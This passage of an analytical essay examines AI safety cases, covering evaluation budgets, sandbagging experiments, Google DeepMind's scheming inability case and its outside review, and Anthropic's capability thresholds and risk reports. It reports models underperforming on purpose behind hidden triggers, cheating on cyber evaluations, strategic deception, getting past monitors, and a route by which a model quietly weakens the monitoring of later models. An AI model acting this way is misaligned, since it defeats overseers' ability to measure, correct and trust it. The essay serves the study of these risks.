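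Failure on a small budget is therefore weak evidence of inability. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study with the security company Irregular, models solved about 8% of the tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI suggests that a model with 5% success at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. In the invented example, that difference alone would exceed a margin of 20. The larger budget would not be expensive for an attacker, as the average run at 50 million tokens cost about $10.

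The scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and keeps it working on a task, also matters. *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)* (2026) reports that one scaffold solved 10 of 33 capture-the-flag challenges, including a challenge that four other scaffolds failed. Each scaffold had one attempt per challenge, so the extra success may be luck. But an evaluator who had tested only the other four would have recorded that challenge as beyond the model.

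Extra effort doesn't always help. *When Skills Don't Help* (2026) found no measurable gain in 180 cyber runs from giving an agent written know-how, though the agent already succeeded in 77.8% of runs without it, which left little room for improvement. AISI found that every model stopped improving within its usual budget on one set of healthcare tasks. The shortfall evidently varies with the domain and the model. Newer models gain more from large budgets than older ones did, so a margin set for an older model may be too narrow for a newer one.

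Evaluators can check whether the score is still rising when the budget runs out. If it is, they have measured a lower limit on the model's ability, and a certifier that needs an upper limit should abstain. But they cannot check what others will do later, and Goemans and colleagues note that some actors keep their improvements secret and that a government may train the model further on private data about vulnerabilities. To allow for both, they propose a conservative threshold, which means a wider margin.

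### Sandbagging

A margin offers little protection against a model that underperforms on purpose, because such a model can score below any cut-off. In 2024 Goemans and colleagues thought deliberate underperformance was very unlikely in the models of the time, and less relevant to a safety case about human misuse.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether evaluators would notice sandbagging. One team prepared five models. Two had learned to imitate a weaker model on some tests unless a hidden trigger appeared. The other three were honest, but two of them had odd habits meant to arouse suspicion. A second team spent up to 160 person-hours trying to identify the sandbaggers by reading transcripts, varying prompts and examining the models' internal activations. It classified only one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three honest models,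 and the only model it was confident about deploying, Cedar, was a sandbagger.

One of the honest models was a copy of a small model that the team already knew to be harmless, padded to look larger. The team gave it a 95% probability of sandbagging, largely because they expected a model of its apparent size to do better.

The team then got permission to train the models, and its score rose to two in five. Training Cedar on one correct solution from a test restored its full performance on that test. Oak, the other sandbagger, is more worrying for the cyber template because it underperformed only on capture-the-flag challenges. The team had no time to train it on those and lowered its estimate that Oak was sandbagging on them from 75% to 45%. After the game, Taylor and colleagues trained Oak on these challenges, and its score rose by 35 percentage points. Training on other kinds of test did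 not help against this selective sandbagging.

These results are somewhat better for an inability case than two in five suggests. The developer doesn't need to know whether a model was sandbagging, only how well it can perform. Training also raised one honest model's score on science questions by ten points, which misled the team, but a developer could use the higher score. This would cause some unnecessary abstention, because training can teach a skill as well as uncover it. Oak gained 35 points from training, whereas its hidden trigger recovered only 13.

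There are reasons to expect worse results in practice. The solutions used for training came from a stronger model, and the developer of the most capable model has no stronger model to use. People would have to write the solutions, which is hardest for the tasks that matter most. Taylor and colleagues also warn that their models may be easier to unlock than one that sandbags in pursuit of its own goals. The study can't provide a detection rate because it had only ten models, including the practice round, and one team of investigators.

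Other ways of catching sandbaggers work only in some conditions:

- **Asking the model.** In *Did you lie?* (2026), an ordinary 70-billion-parameter model with no known sandbagging gave false confessions to 3 of 11 questions about it, and an 8-billion-parameter model to 6 of 11.
- **Looking for scores below chance.** Someone who guesses on 100 questions with four options each will get ten or fewer right about once in 7,000 attempts, so such a score suggests that they know the answers and are avoiding them. Clinicians use this to detect faked memory loss. But in *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026), small models told to underperform mostly favoured certain answer positions instead of avoiding the right answers. A model that imitates a weaker one would pass this check as well.
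- **Reading the model's reasoning.** In *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026), nearly all the sandbagging was visible in what the model wrote before answering. Taylor and colleagues' models had learned to underperform directly, so they had no need to reason about it.
- **Probing the activations.** Probes for deception gave the right signal on Cedar, but they also reacted to harmless habits such as double negatives, and the team didn't trust them. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) cites later work in which probes generalised poorly from one type of deception to another.

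Scores can also overstate a model's ability. AISI reported in July 2026 that every model in one analysis had tried to cheat in some cyber evaluations. If the evaluators miss successful cheating, the model's score will be too high, and the certifier may abstain unnecessarily.

### When an easier proxy makes the test conservative

Defenders of inability arguments can accept much of this and reply that the proxy tasks are easier than causing the harm. A model that can't find a planted flaw in a practice program is very unlikely to find an unknown one in a power company's network. Clymer and colleagues recommend testing easier versions of a dangerous task because the gap in difficulty serves as a safety margin. AISI's simulated networks are easier than a real target in that they have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

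The reply works if the proxy is easier for the model, and how hard people find a task is a poor guide to how hard the model will find it. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* notes that AI struggles with some tasks that humans do quickly, and easily completes others that humans find hard. AISI also found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite. A developer therefore needs many proxies, and evidence that success on them predicts success on the harder task.

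The skill being tested must also be one that the attacker can't get elsewhere. Suppose an attack has five steps and the model can do four. Alone, it always fails to complete the attack, but a person who can do the fifth step may succeed with its help. A test of the complete attack would certify this model even though it provides most of what the attacker needs. Testing each step separately avoids this mistake, and so does an experiment with human volunteers, provided they are as skilled and determined as real attackers.

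Finally, the gap in difficulty has to be larger than the elicitation shortfall. The gap gives no guarantee against sandbagging, because a model can deliberately fail an easy test as well as a hard one. But sandbagging is easier to notice on easy tests, since it would be suspicious if a model that writes good software couldn't read a simple configuration file.

Developers choose the proxies, and a hard proxy makes a certificate easier to get. Goemans and colleagues list as a defeater the possibility that evaluators under commercial pressure may pick tasks that the model does badly on. Barrett and colleagues suggest that teams check whether their proxy is unusually difficult and, if so, replace it with an easier one. They also want outside reviewers whose job is to find flaws in the case.

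Easy proxy tasks reduce coverage as models improve. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, leading models completed apprentice-level cyber tasks about half the time by late 2025, up from just over 10% in early 2024. By May 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had solved all six of AISI's longest narrow tasks, each of which takes an expert at least eight hours. It had also completed both simulated network attacks, succeeding in six of ten attempts at one and three of ten at the other. A developer who applied the template's apprentice threshold to such a model would have to abstain, although AISI's tests don't measure whether the model could break into a well-defended network. Smaller models may still qualify, though perhaps not for long. AISI found that the best models with published weights were only four to seven months behind the leading closed ones on cyber tasks.

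## Google DeepMind's scheming inability case and its outside review

Google DeepMind's inability case is about scheming, in which a model does harm by secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend, rather than by helping an attacker as in the cyber template. Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues presented the case in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025) and concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro was "almost certainly incapable" of causing severe harm this way while the company used it internally, whether by sabotaging code, sabotaging research or steering important decisions.

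Their argument has two premises:

1. To cause severe harm by scheming, a model needs both top human-level stealth and at least basic situational awareness.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of the two.

In symbols, the first premise is H → (S ∧ A) and the second is ¬S ∨ ¬A, which together imply ¬H. The argument is valid and favors the developer, who has to establish only one inability. If the tests turn out to be wrong about awareness, the case can still rely on the model's inability to act stealthily.

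Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) defines situational awareness as the ability to work out and use relevant details of the deployment setting, and stealth as the ability to get around basic oversight. The "top human-level" standard comes from a comparison with employees. Phuong and colleagues argue that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over the company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill to do either. They don't define "top human-level" or "basic" precisely.

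This comparison makes the case an unusual inability argument, because it doesn't hold if every restriction is removed. The first premise is true only if people watch the model about as closely as they watch one another. A model with no oversight could do harm without stealth. The case is therefore partly a control argument, and its soundness depends on both the models' capabilities and how Google DeepMind supervises them.

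### Sixteen tests and a list of doubts

Phuong and colleagues used five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. In the stealth tests, the model has a devious goal and must reach it without arousing suspicion. In one, it works as a customer support agent that could get through more tickets by breaking the rules, while a separate system occasionally checks for violations and penalises them. Others test whether it can cover up its actions, get past a monitor or sway a person's decision. In the situational awareness tests, the model works as an agent on a task it can finish only by discovering something about its own set-up, such as a setting that limits the length of its output.

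Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on both suites, with some exceptions. In the test of swaying decisions, the models succeeded undetected in 35% to 56% of cases.

The authors acknowledged that their human baselines were few and noisy, advised taking them "with a pinch of salt", and called their thresholds "somewhat arbitrary". They said the tests might be too hard or too specific to reveal much about sabotage of code or research, later scaffolds might raise the scores, and the model might have recognised the tests or sandbagged. They also had doubts about the comparison with employees, because a model can work faster than people can follow, may get more opportunities to do harm, and may write code too sophisticated for reviewers to understand. Close supervision is also expensive, so a company may settle for less of it.

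They still expected the case to hold in the near future. That may well have been right, but they didn't assign a probability to any of these doubts, so a reader can't tell how much confidence in the case should remain.

### The outside review

In April 2026 a team led by Stephen Barrett published *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, or about four person-months. Google DeepMind clarified the intent of the case's top claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end. The published review includes no reply from the company.

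The team used Assurance 2.0, a method for building and examining safety cases in safety-critical industries. Robin Bloomfield, who developed it with John Rushby, co-wrote the review. Like the cyber template, an Assurance 2.0 case is a tree of claims, arguments and evidence. Every step needs its own justification, such as a reason to think the smaller claims leave nothing out. Reviewers look for defeaters, weigh the evidence and build counter-cases, structured arguments that the case fails to establish its conclusion. The method's standard is "indefeasible" confidence, meaning that no remaining credible doubt could change the conclusion.

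Abstention is the default under that standard. The reviewers also set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, to counter the developer's own bias, so their finding that the case was incomplete is unsurprising. Some of their complaints are about format. They also held the case to the standard for a deployment decision, though they could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used it for one. For these reasons, the specific gaps they found are more informative than their overall verdict.

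The case never defines "severe harm". Another Google DeepMind paper describes severe harm as incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and leaves the exact threshold to society. The reviewers had to define it themselves, as a single incident that causes losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties.

The case also does not describe the system it is meant to certify. "Internal deployment" could mean use within Google DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, some of whom maintain Android, Chrome and Search. The reviewers made their own model of such a system, with eleven components, including the language model, its memory, tools and permissions, and the people who approve its work. They say the tests cover only the language model. This is a little unfair, because by their own account the awareness tests run the model as an agent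 on a Linux machine with access to configuration files. But the tests do not include memory that builds up across sessions or reproduce the permissions and monitors the model would have in real use.

The case has no firm expiry date either. Phuong and colleagues meant it to cover "immediate successors" within about four months, but they did not tie this limit to anything measurable. As the reviewers point out, the company is working to make its models better at planning, understanding people and using information about their surroundings because customers want these abilities, but the same abilities would undermine the case.

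Most seriously, the evidence for the first premise is thin. Phuong and colleagues cite "expert consensus" and two sources for the claim that scheming requires situational awareness. One source describes how a deceptive model might reason about its training but doesn't establish how much awareness the model would need. The other also discusses ways for training to go wrong that require no awareness. The claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm is supposed to be supported by "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph comparing models with employees.

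### What two accidents show

The reviewers offer two counterexamples to this last claim, in which faulty software caused large losses without anyone needing to be good at hiding things. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

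Knight Capital's loss was less than half of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold, so it doesn't count as severe harm under their definition, but CrowdStrike's outage does. The claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm is therefore false if taken literally.

How much this damages the case depends on which conclusion the case is meant to support. The top claim in the argument's diagram is that the model could not cause severe harm even if it were misaligned. This claim is very broad and does not mention scheming. The reviewers understood the omission to be deliberate, on the assumption that oversight would stop severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. The CrowdStrike outage is direct evidence against that assumption, since a model that writes software could make the same kind of mistake.

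The outage is weaker evidence on the narrower conclusion about scheming, because nobody at CrowdStrike was trying to cause it. A saboteur has to find a flaw that does great damage, passes the checks and looks like an honest mistake, which takes some stealth. But a saboteur can choose the target and the moment, and only one bad change has to get through. The outage therefore casts doubt on whether sabotage requires *top* human-level stealth, but it doesn't show how much stealth would be enough.

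The review's appendix names a better example but does not discuss it. In 2008 the French bank Société Générale lost €4.9 billion closing out positions that one of its traders had concealed. This was deliberate deception under ordinary oversight, and the loss was well above $1 billion. Phuong and colleagues could reply that the trader must have been one of the exceptionally skilled few. But without a definition of "top human-level" that someone could apply before the loss occurs, they could give the same reply to every counterexample.

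The reviewers also describe a slower route to harm. Google uses Gemini models to write and review code, and some of that code may go into the systems that test and monitor later models. A misaligned model could weaken those systems slightly, and a more capable successor could exploit the weakness months later. If the model produces more code than people can check carefully, it may not need much stealth. The reviewers rate the plausibility of this route as low to moderate, but rising. If they are right, a false certificate for one model could make the next model's certificate less reliable.

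One of their counter-cases applies to oversight in general, since people tire of alerts, trust a system more the longer it works well, and approve things under time pressure. Another is that test results alone never justify deployment in aviation or nuclear power, where companies must also show that they control changes to the product, protect the integrity of their tests and have people with the authority to stop a release. In the follow-up *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) tried reusing Google DeepMind's case for a fictional robotics company that wants an AI coding agent. They withdrew the premise about oversight because a customer can hardly take over an assumption about how closely another company watches its staff.

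### "Both" or "either"

The reviewers also dispute that scheming requires both abilities. A model with stealth but no situational awareness might find everything it needs to know in its instructions. A model with awareness but little stealth might persuade employees to relax their oversight. (The second example depends on definitions, since Phuong and colleagues count swaying a decision undetected as a form of stealth.) They recommend that the developer show both abilities to be absent, which changes when the case can certify a model:

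| What the tests cannot rule out | Original case | Reviewers' version |
|---|---|---|
| Neither ability | certify | certify |
| Situational awareness only | certify | abstain |
| Stealth only | certify | abstain |
| Both abilities | abstain | abstain |

The reviewers' version is safer and has lower coverage. It still doesn't protect against accidents, which require neither ability.

### From failed tests to missing abilities

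Even if the first premise is true, the second still requires inferring that the model lacks the ability because it failed these tests. The reviewers direct their most detailed counter-case at this inference. They ask how much more likely the failures would be if the model lacked the ability than if it had it.

An example with invented numbers shows why this matters. Suppose a model without basic situational awareness fails each test 95% of the time, and a model with it fails 60% of the time, perhaps because it uses tools poorly. Each failure then multiplies the odds that the ability is missing by 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6. If the odds start even, failures on eleven independent tests would raise the probability that the ability is missing to over 99%, compared with 80% after failures on three.

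The reviewers count roughly three distinct tests among the eleven for awareness. Nine check whether the model notices that it has to change a configuration file, one involves a broken tool, and one involves information in logs. Of the five stealth tests, the reviewers think only two, on covering tracks and getting past a monitor, provide much support for the case. They count two others as weak evidence against it. Overall, they find moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot reliably do what these tests require, and only weak support for the claim that it lacks the abilities that matter in deployment. They give no numbers because the estimates would be too subjective, and the two reviewers who weighed the evidence found the exercise more useful than its results.

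Sandbagging is a particular problem here. A model that recognises a test and fails it convincingly is showing situational awareness and stealth, the very abilities that its failure is supposed to rule out. It could also fail both suites, so having two separate ways to establish the conclusion offers no protection. The reviewers have no evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro did this. Their complaint is that Phuong and colleagues acknowledge the possibility and then rely on the scores anyway, without any technique for detecting or preventing it. (Google DeepMind has since given the subject some attention: its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.)

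The reviewers also object that the tests measure what a model does, not what it is aware of, so a model might fail because it lacks persistence or skill with tools. An inability argument can still rest on any missing skill, because a model that can't act on what it knows can't do much harm with it. But some missing skills are easy to supply. With a better scaffold or a memory that lasts between sessions, the same model might pass, and a certificate based on its earlier failure would then be false.

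Their most sweeping objection is to black-box testing itself. For systems that could do severe harm, they write, engineers typically have to show failure probabilities of around one in a billion, and no known method does this by black-box testing alone. By the 3/n rule, showing this would take about three billion independent trials without a failure. The figure doesn't transfer neatly to an inability case, which is about whether a model can do something, not how often it does. But if a decision needs that much confidence, no plausible extension of the sixteen tests will provide it, and the developer needs other kinds of evidence.

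### What happens when the case cannot certify

By its own logic, the case would have to abstain once the evidence no longer ruled out a model with both abilities. That could happen if the model did well on both suites or if the developer stopped trusting the scores. Phuong and colleagues set thresholds for the tests, but the reviewers found no measurable conditions under which the case as a whole would lapse. The reviewers recommend adding an argument about what observed behaviour would invalidate the case.

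Google DeepMind had a name for abstention in its wider policy before it set a clear consequence for abstaining on misalignment risk. In November 2025, the company explained that if it cannot rule out that a model has reached a dangerous capability level, it records this and applies safeguards accordingly. However, the September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* describes its misalignment levels as "exploratory and intended for illustration only" and sets no explicit criteria for accepting the risk.

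Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) goes further. It defines a level of stealth and situational awareness at which, without additional safeguards, "we cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". Once a model reaches it, the company will periodically assess the remaining risk, including the risk from sensitive internal uses such as building security infrastructure. If that risk is unacceptable, it will add safeguards such as monitoring the model's reasoning. The company can also accept the risk if it judges that the model is very unlikely to have dangerous inclinations, which replaces the inability argument with one about trustworthiness. It requires a full safety case only at higher levels. (The new version is dated ten days before the review, so it isn't a reply to the published paper.)

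This is a real fallback, but the company has to decide when it applies. A commentary titled *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the definition "notably vague" and says it is unclear which evaluations would determine whether a model has reached the level.

So far Google DeepMind has not had to abstain on any model for which it has given results. In November 2025 it reported that Gemini 3 Pro solved three of the eleven situational awareness challenges and one of the four stealth challenges, results similar to those of the Gemini 2.5 models. Outside testers had found that the model had a substantial tendency towards strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. Google DeepMind judged this very unlikely to cause severe harm because the model wasn't capable enough of stealth and situational awareness. The company was by then using its inability argument to discount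 evidence of actual deception. The argument had some independent support, since outside testers also thought the model unlikely to be capable of catastrophic sabotage of AI research.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), a model card from February, reports that the model succeeded almost every time on three situational awareness challenges that no earlier model had solved consistently. Its results on the other awareness challenges were uneven, so the company still placed it below the alert threshold. Its stealth scores were similar to Gemini 3 Pro's. If awareness keeps improving faster than stealth, the original case will continue to certify new models based on the stealth tests alone. Under the reviewers' version, the company would have to abstain as soon as it could no longer rule out basic situational awareness.

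## Ruling out dangerous capabilities at Anthropic and OpenAI

Google DeepMind has not yet had to abstain under its scheming case, but Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, abstained on a different danger in May 2025. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a voluntary framework introduced in 2023, lists dangerous capabilities and the safeguards each one requires. When Anthropic announced the decision, it explained that a model needed stronger safeguards if it had reached a capability threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that it was sufficiently far below. The stronger safeguards therefore applied when Anthropic was unsure, and also when a model fell only just short of the threshold.

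### The decision on Claude Opus 4

The threshold concerned whether a model could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had ruled this out for Claude Sonnet 3.7 in February 2025, but warned that it might not be able to do so for the next models. Claude Opus 4 did better on the tests, and Anthropic could "no longer confidently rule out" such help. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, did not claim to know that the model was risky, but said "we at least feel it's close enough that we can't rule it out."

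The rule in Anthropic's own announcement required the stronger safeguards, because the company had not determined that Opus 4 was far enough below the threshold. Anthropic nevertheless described adopting them as proactive and pointed out that its policy allowed it to err on the side of caution.

The fallback was ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), a package of safeguards. Earlier models had only ASL-2, under which Anthropic trained them to refuse dangerous requests and protected their weights against opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 added classifiers, separate models that read requests and answers as they appear and block a narrow class of weapons-related content. It also added more than 100 security controls and a bug bounty for finding ways around the classifiers. One control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, which makes theft harder because the weights are a very large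 file. The measures were meant to stop extended help with making a weapon, and Anthropic did not try to block single facts that anyone can look up.

In the same decision, Anthropic ruled out a need for the level of protection above ASL-3 for Opus 4. It therefore abstained at the ASL-3 threshold but certified the model as below the next one.

Anthropic also reserved the right to relax the safeguards if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the measures as preparation for models that were increasingly likely to need them, and the verdicts on later models moved in that direction.

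But the fallback had a gap from the first day. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports the company's disclosure in August 2026 that the classifiers had not run on its contractors' chats with the models from May 2025 until April 2026. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary written from a security perspective, notes that nobody at the company had noticed for eleven months and that Anthropic retroactively worsened its rating for this kind of risk. Contractors are a smaller worry than anonymous users, and there is no sign here that any of them wanted a weapon. Still, a policy of applying the safeguards whenever there is doubt depends on somebody checking that they are on.

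### The verdicts since then

Anthropic now uses the name CB-1 for the ability to help people who have basic training produce known chemical or biological weapons. CB-2 is a higher threshold that covers novel ones. AI R&D-4, a threshold from March 2025, was the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research.

| Date | Model | Threshold or risk | Verdict | Main evidence | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
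| February 2025 | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Known weapons | Ruled out | Anthropic's own tests | ASL-2 |
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Known weapons | Not ruled out | Better test results | ASL-3 |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | AI R&D-4 | Not crossed, but hard to rule out | Partly subjective assessments | Promise of sabotage reports on more capable models |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | AI R&D-4 | Not crossed, and harder to rule out | Partly subjective assessments | Sabotage report published anyway |
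| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | CB-1 | Probably crossed | Advice that saves even experts much time | Classifiers and access controls |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Misalignment | Risk "very low" | Alignment tests | Safeguards on Fable 5 |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Automated R&D | Not crossed | Not close to replacing Anthropic's researchers | None required |
| August 2026 | Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2 | Misalignment | Risk "low" | A layered argument in a risk report | Higher published rating |
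| September 2026 | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | CB-1 and CB-2 | CB-1 crossed, CB-2 not | Judged unable to replace rare experts | Same biology safeguards as Fable 5 |
| November 2026 | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | CB-2 and automated R&D | Neither crossed | An exercise with expert teams, among other evidence | Safeguards on Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 by application |

For known weapons, the answer went from "no" to "unknown" to "probably yes" in 14 months. *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on the Mythos Preview system card, records that Anthropic still thought the risk of catastrophe was "very low but not negligible" because of its safeguards. So the company stopped certifying inability and began to rely on control, as Clymer and colleagues expected developers to do.

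The same question then arose for CB-2, the higher threshold. In the Mythos 5.1 system card, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that the model could not replace the rare experts needed for a novel weapon. Under the May 2025 rule, that uncertainty would have raised the question of whether the model was *sufficiently* far below the threshold.

### When a test can no longer rule anything out

An easy test can't certify that a model is safe once the model passes it. Making a weapon takes more than the biology in an exam, so a model that gets full marks may or may not be dangerous. When Anthropic announced the third version of its policy in February 2026, it explained that its models knew enough biology to pass the tests that evaluators could run quickly, but that these results were not strong evidence of high risk.

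The company had lost its safety margin even earlier. The original policy included a sixfold buffer for scaling, so that a verdict would still hold for somewhat larger models. In October 2024 Anthropic acknowledged in its log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026) that tests in one domain had not been designed to establish this buffer. It lacked methods to predict that far ahead with confidence, so it had relied on "empirical observations and rough predictions". It also admitted that some tests had lacked basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several attempts. It thought the resulting risk was low, which was probably right for the models of 2024.

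Tests of AI research ability had the same problem as those of biology. By August 2026, according to the security commentary, Anthropic's best task-based tests in this area had saturated, meaning that the models scored too well for the results to distinguish a capable research assistant from a replacement for the staff. Outside evaluators have similar trouble. In a November 2026 update from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure" (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

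In place of the tests, developers rely mostly on people's judgment. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, but conceded that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Some of this evidence comes from staff surveys, which METR later used too. Such surveys are flawed as a certifier because respondents work for the developer and have to guess how productive they would be without the model.

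The latest verdict on CB-2 relied on judgment. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), quotes the results of an exercise in which teams of experts used Mythos 5.2 on two scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare earths. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for reports written with Claude Opus 5.5. Of 32 participants, 27 thought the task would have been impossible in 16 hours without the model. But no report has ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model cited papers of little relevance and presented small variations on existing work as new ideas.

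If CB-2 means replacing a world-class specialist, the model's poor judgment is a good reason to say it falls short. But the teams also had considerable trouble with the software around the model, and Anthropic grants that these problems did not necessarily reflect the model's ability. The low feasibility scores are therefore a lower bound on what the model could do with better elicitation.

Mowshowitz agrees with the verdict but complains that Anthropic has not made clear what number would have led to the opposite one. He describes the method as gathering a lot of data and then going by "vibes", which mostly leads to good decisions but may not catch a sudden jump in ability before it happens.

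### From rule-outs to risk reports

Under the 2025 policy, if a model crossed AI R&D-4, Anthropic had to make an affirmative case that identified the main risks from a model pursuing goals of its own and explained how the company had reduced them. When it released Opus 4.5, Anthropic promised to write a report of this kind, on the risk of sabotage, for every clearly more capable model. It therefore prepared one for Opus 4.6, whether or not its verdict on the threshold was right.

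This is a sensible way to deal with an unreliable certifier, because a wrong "no" does little damage if the developer does what a "yes" would require anyway. It worked here because the required step was a document, which is easier to supply than, for example, security against a foreign intelligence service.

Two weeks later, version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy made such documents central by introducing risk reports, which cover all publicly deployed models and some internal ones. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July and was still current in December, the company publishes a report every three to six months. Each report describes the evidence and the safeguards, rates the remaining risk, and explains whether the models' benefits justify it. The chief executive and the "responsible scaling officer" decide whether the assessment is good enough.

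The rewrite also changed what Anthropic promises. Earlier versions committed it to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other companies did. The third version separates the measures Anthropic plans to take regardless from a more demanding list for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot follow alone. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Oxford research centre GovAI, notes that some items on the industry list used to be unilateral commitments. The ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons remain binding.

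The result of a rule-out changes what happens next, whereas the rating in a risk report can rise by one step without triggering anything. In its report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic rated the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models" and thought it would have to speed up its work on safeguards to keep risks low. It had also found errors in its own procedures that would be unacceptable for more capable models.

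### Misalignment: from "very low" to "low"

The August 2026 report raised the rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings, which is the risk that a model with wide access inside an important organisation sabotages it and makes a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes a layered argument that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that the misalignment Anthropic knows about would do little harm on average, that severe and pervasive undetected misalignment is very unlikely, and that monitoring and other controls would probably prevent much of the damage if those claims were wrong.

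Anthropic's argument combines what Clymer and colleagues call inability, trustworthiness and control. It weakens gradually, whereas Google DeepMind's scheming case fails all at once when a model has both stealth and situational awareness. If models become better at covert action, the other layers of Anthropic's argument still provide some assurance, and the risk rating rises one step.

It is difficult to judge how much weight these claims deserve. The claim about hidden misalignment, for instance, draws on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, a review of the actual training, and tests of the finished models. Two of the four support only "somewhat unlikely", and the report combines all four into "very unlikely". That is reasonable if the four kinds of evidence fail for different reasons. But Anthropic itself lists the possibility that models recognise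 tests more often than it believes, which would undermine both the tests of the finished models and the experience with earlier ones.

The new rating doesn't seem to result from a specific discovery. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports growing uncertainty about autonomous models, though the arguments would probably still have supported "very low". Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 had still described the alignment risk from Fable 5 as very low. Fable 5 is the same model as Mythos 5 with stricter safeguards, so the change must come from Model 2, from a reassessment of Mythos 5, or from both.

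A rating that goes up on uncertainty alone is a good sign that the company is honest with itself. But the higher rating had few practical consequences, because the policy's commitment for this threshold is that Anthropic describe its models' abilities, its monitoring and the level of risk, and it had just done that.

### Thresholds that moved

The August report lists updated thresholds for both novel weapons and automated AI research. Anthropic reworded the threshold for novel weapons in May 2026. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the old threshold covered models that could assist "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". To meet the new one, a model must be able to replace one of a small number of world-leading specialists (the policy suggests hundreds) through the whole process from design to use.

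Anthropic called this a clarification in a system card, but its log of policy changes says that it revised the threshold "to better track the threat model of concern". The change matters for Mythos 5.2, because a model that saves expert teams weeks of work but has poor judgment could plausibly meet the old wording but does not meet the new one. The new wording may well describe the danger better, if scarce expertise is what prevents novel weapons. But the verdicts of 2025 and late 2026 are not directly comparable, because they are based on different thresholds.

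The threshold for automated research has changed more. In February 2026 Anthropic was struggling to rule out that a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher. The current policy has no such threshold. It counts automated R&D as reached in either of two situations:

- Models could replace *all* of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.
- AI progress runs, or is about to run, at double the rate that the company would otherwise expect, and at double the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed much. It must also be plausible that automation is a substantial cause, and that the trend will accelerate further.

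"Double" means as much progress in one year as previously took two. If the old pace was a ninefold improvement a year, as in the policy's example, the doubled pace is 9 × 9 = 81-fold, not 18-fold. Version 3.1 had already made clear that doubling researchers' productivity would not count, because twice the input may not produce twice the progress.

A less visible change is in who gets the benefit of the doubt. In May 2025 a model needed safeguards unless Anthropic had determined that it was safely below the threshold. The automated R&D threshold now counts as met "if we determine" that one of the two conditions holds. An undecided case used to end in stronger safeguards, and on this wording it ends in "not crossed". (The word "plausible" in the second condition softens this, since the company need not prove that automation caused the acceleration.)

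Two of Anthropic's commitments apply only if Anthropic itself finds that a model has crossed this threshold. A full outside review is compulsory only if a report covering such a model is so heavily redacted that readers cannot judge its conclusions for themselves. Anthropic has also promised that, if it has such a model and a clear lead over its competitors, it will delay development until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

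### METR's reviews

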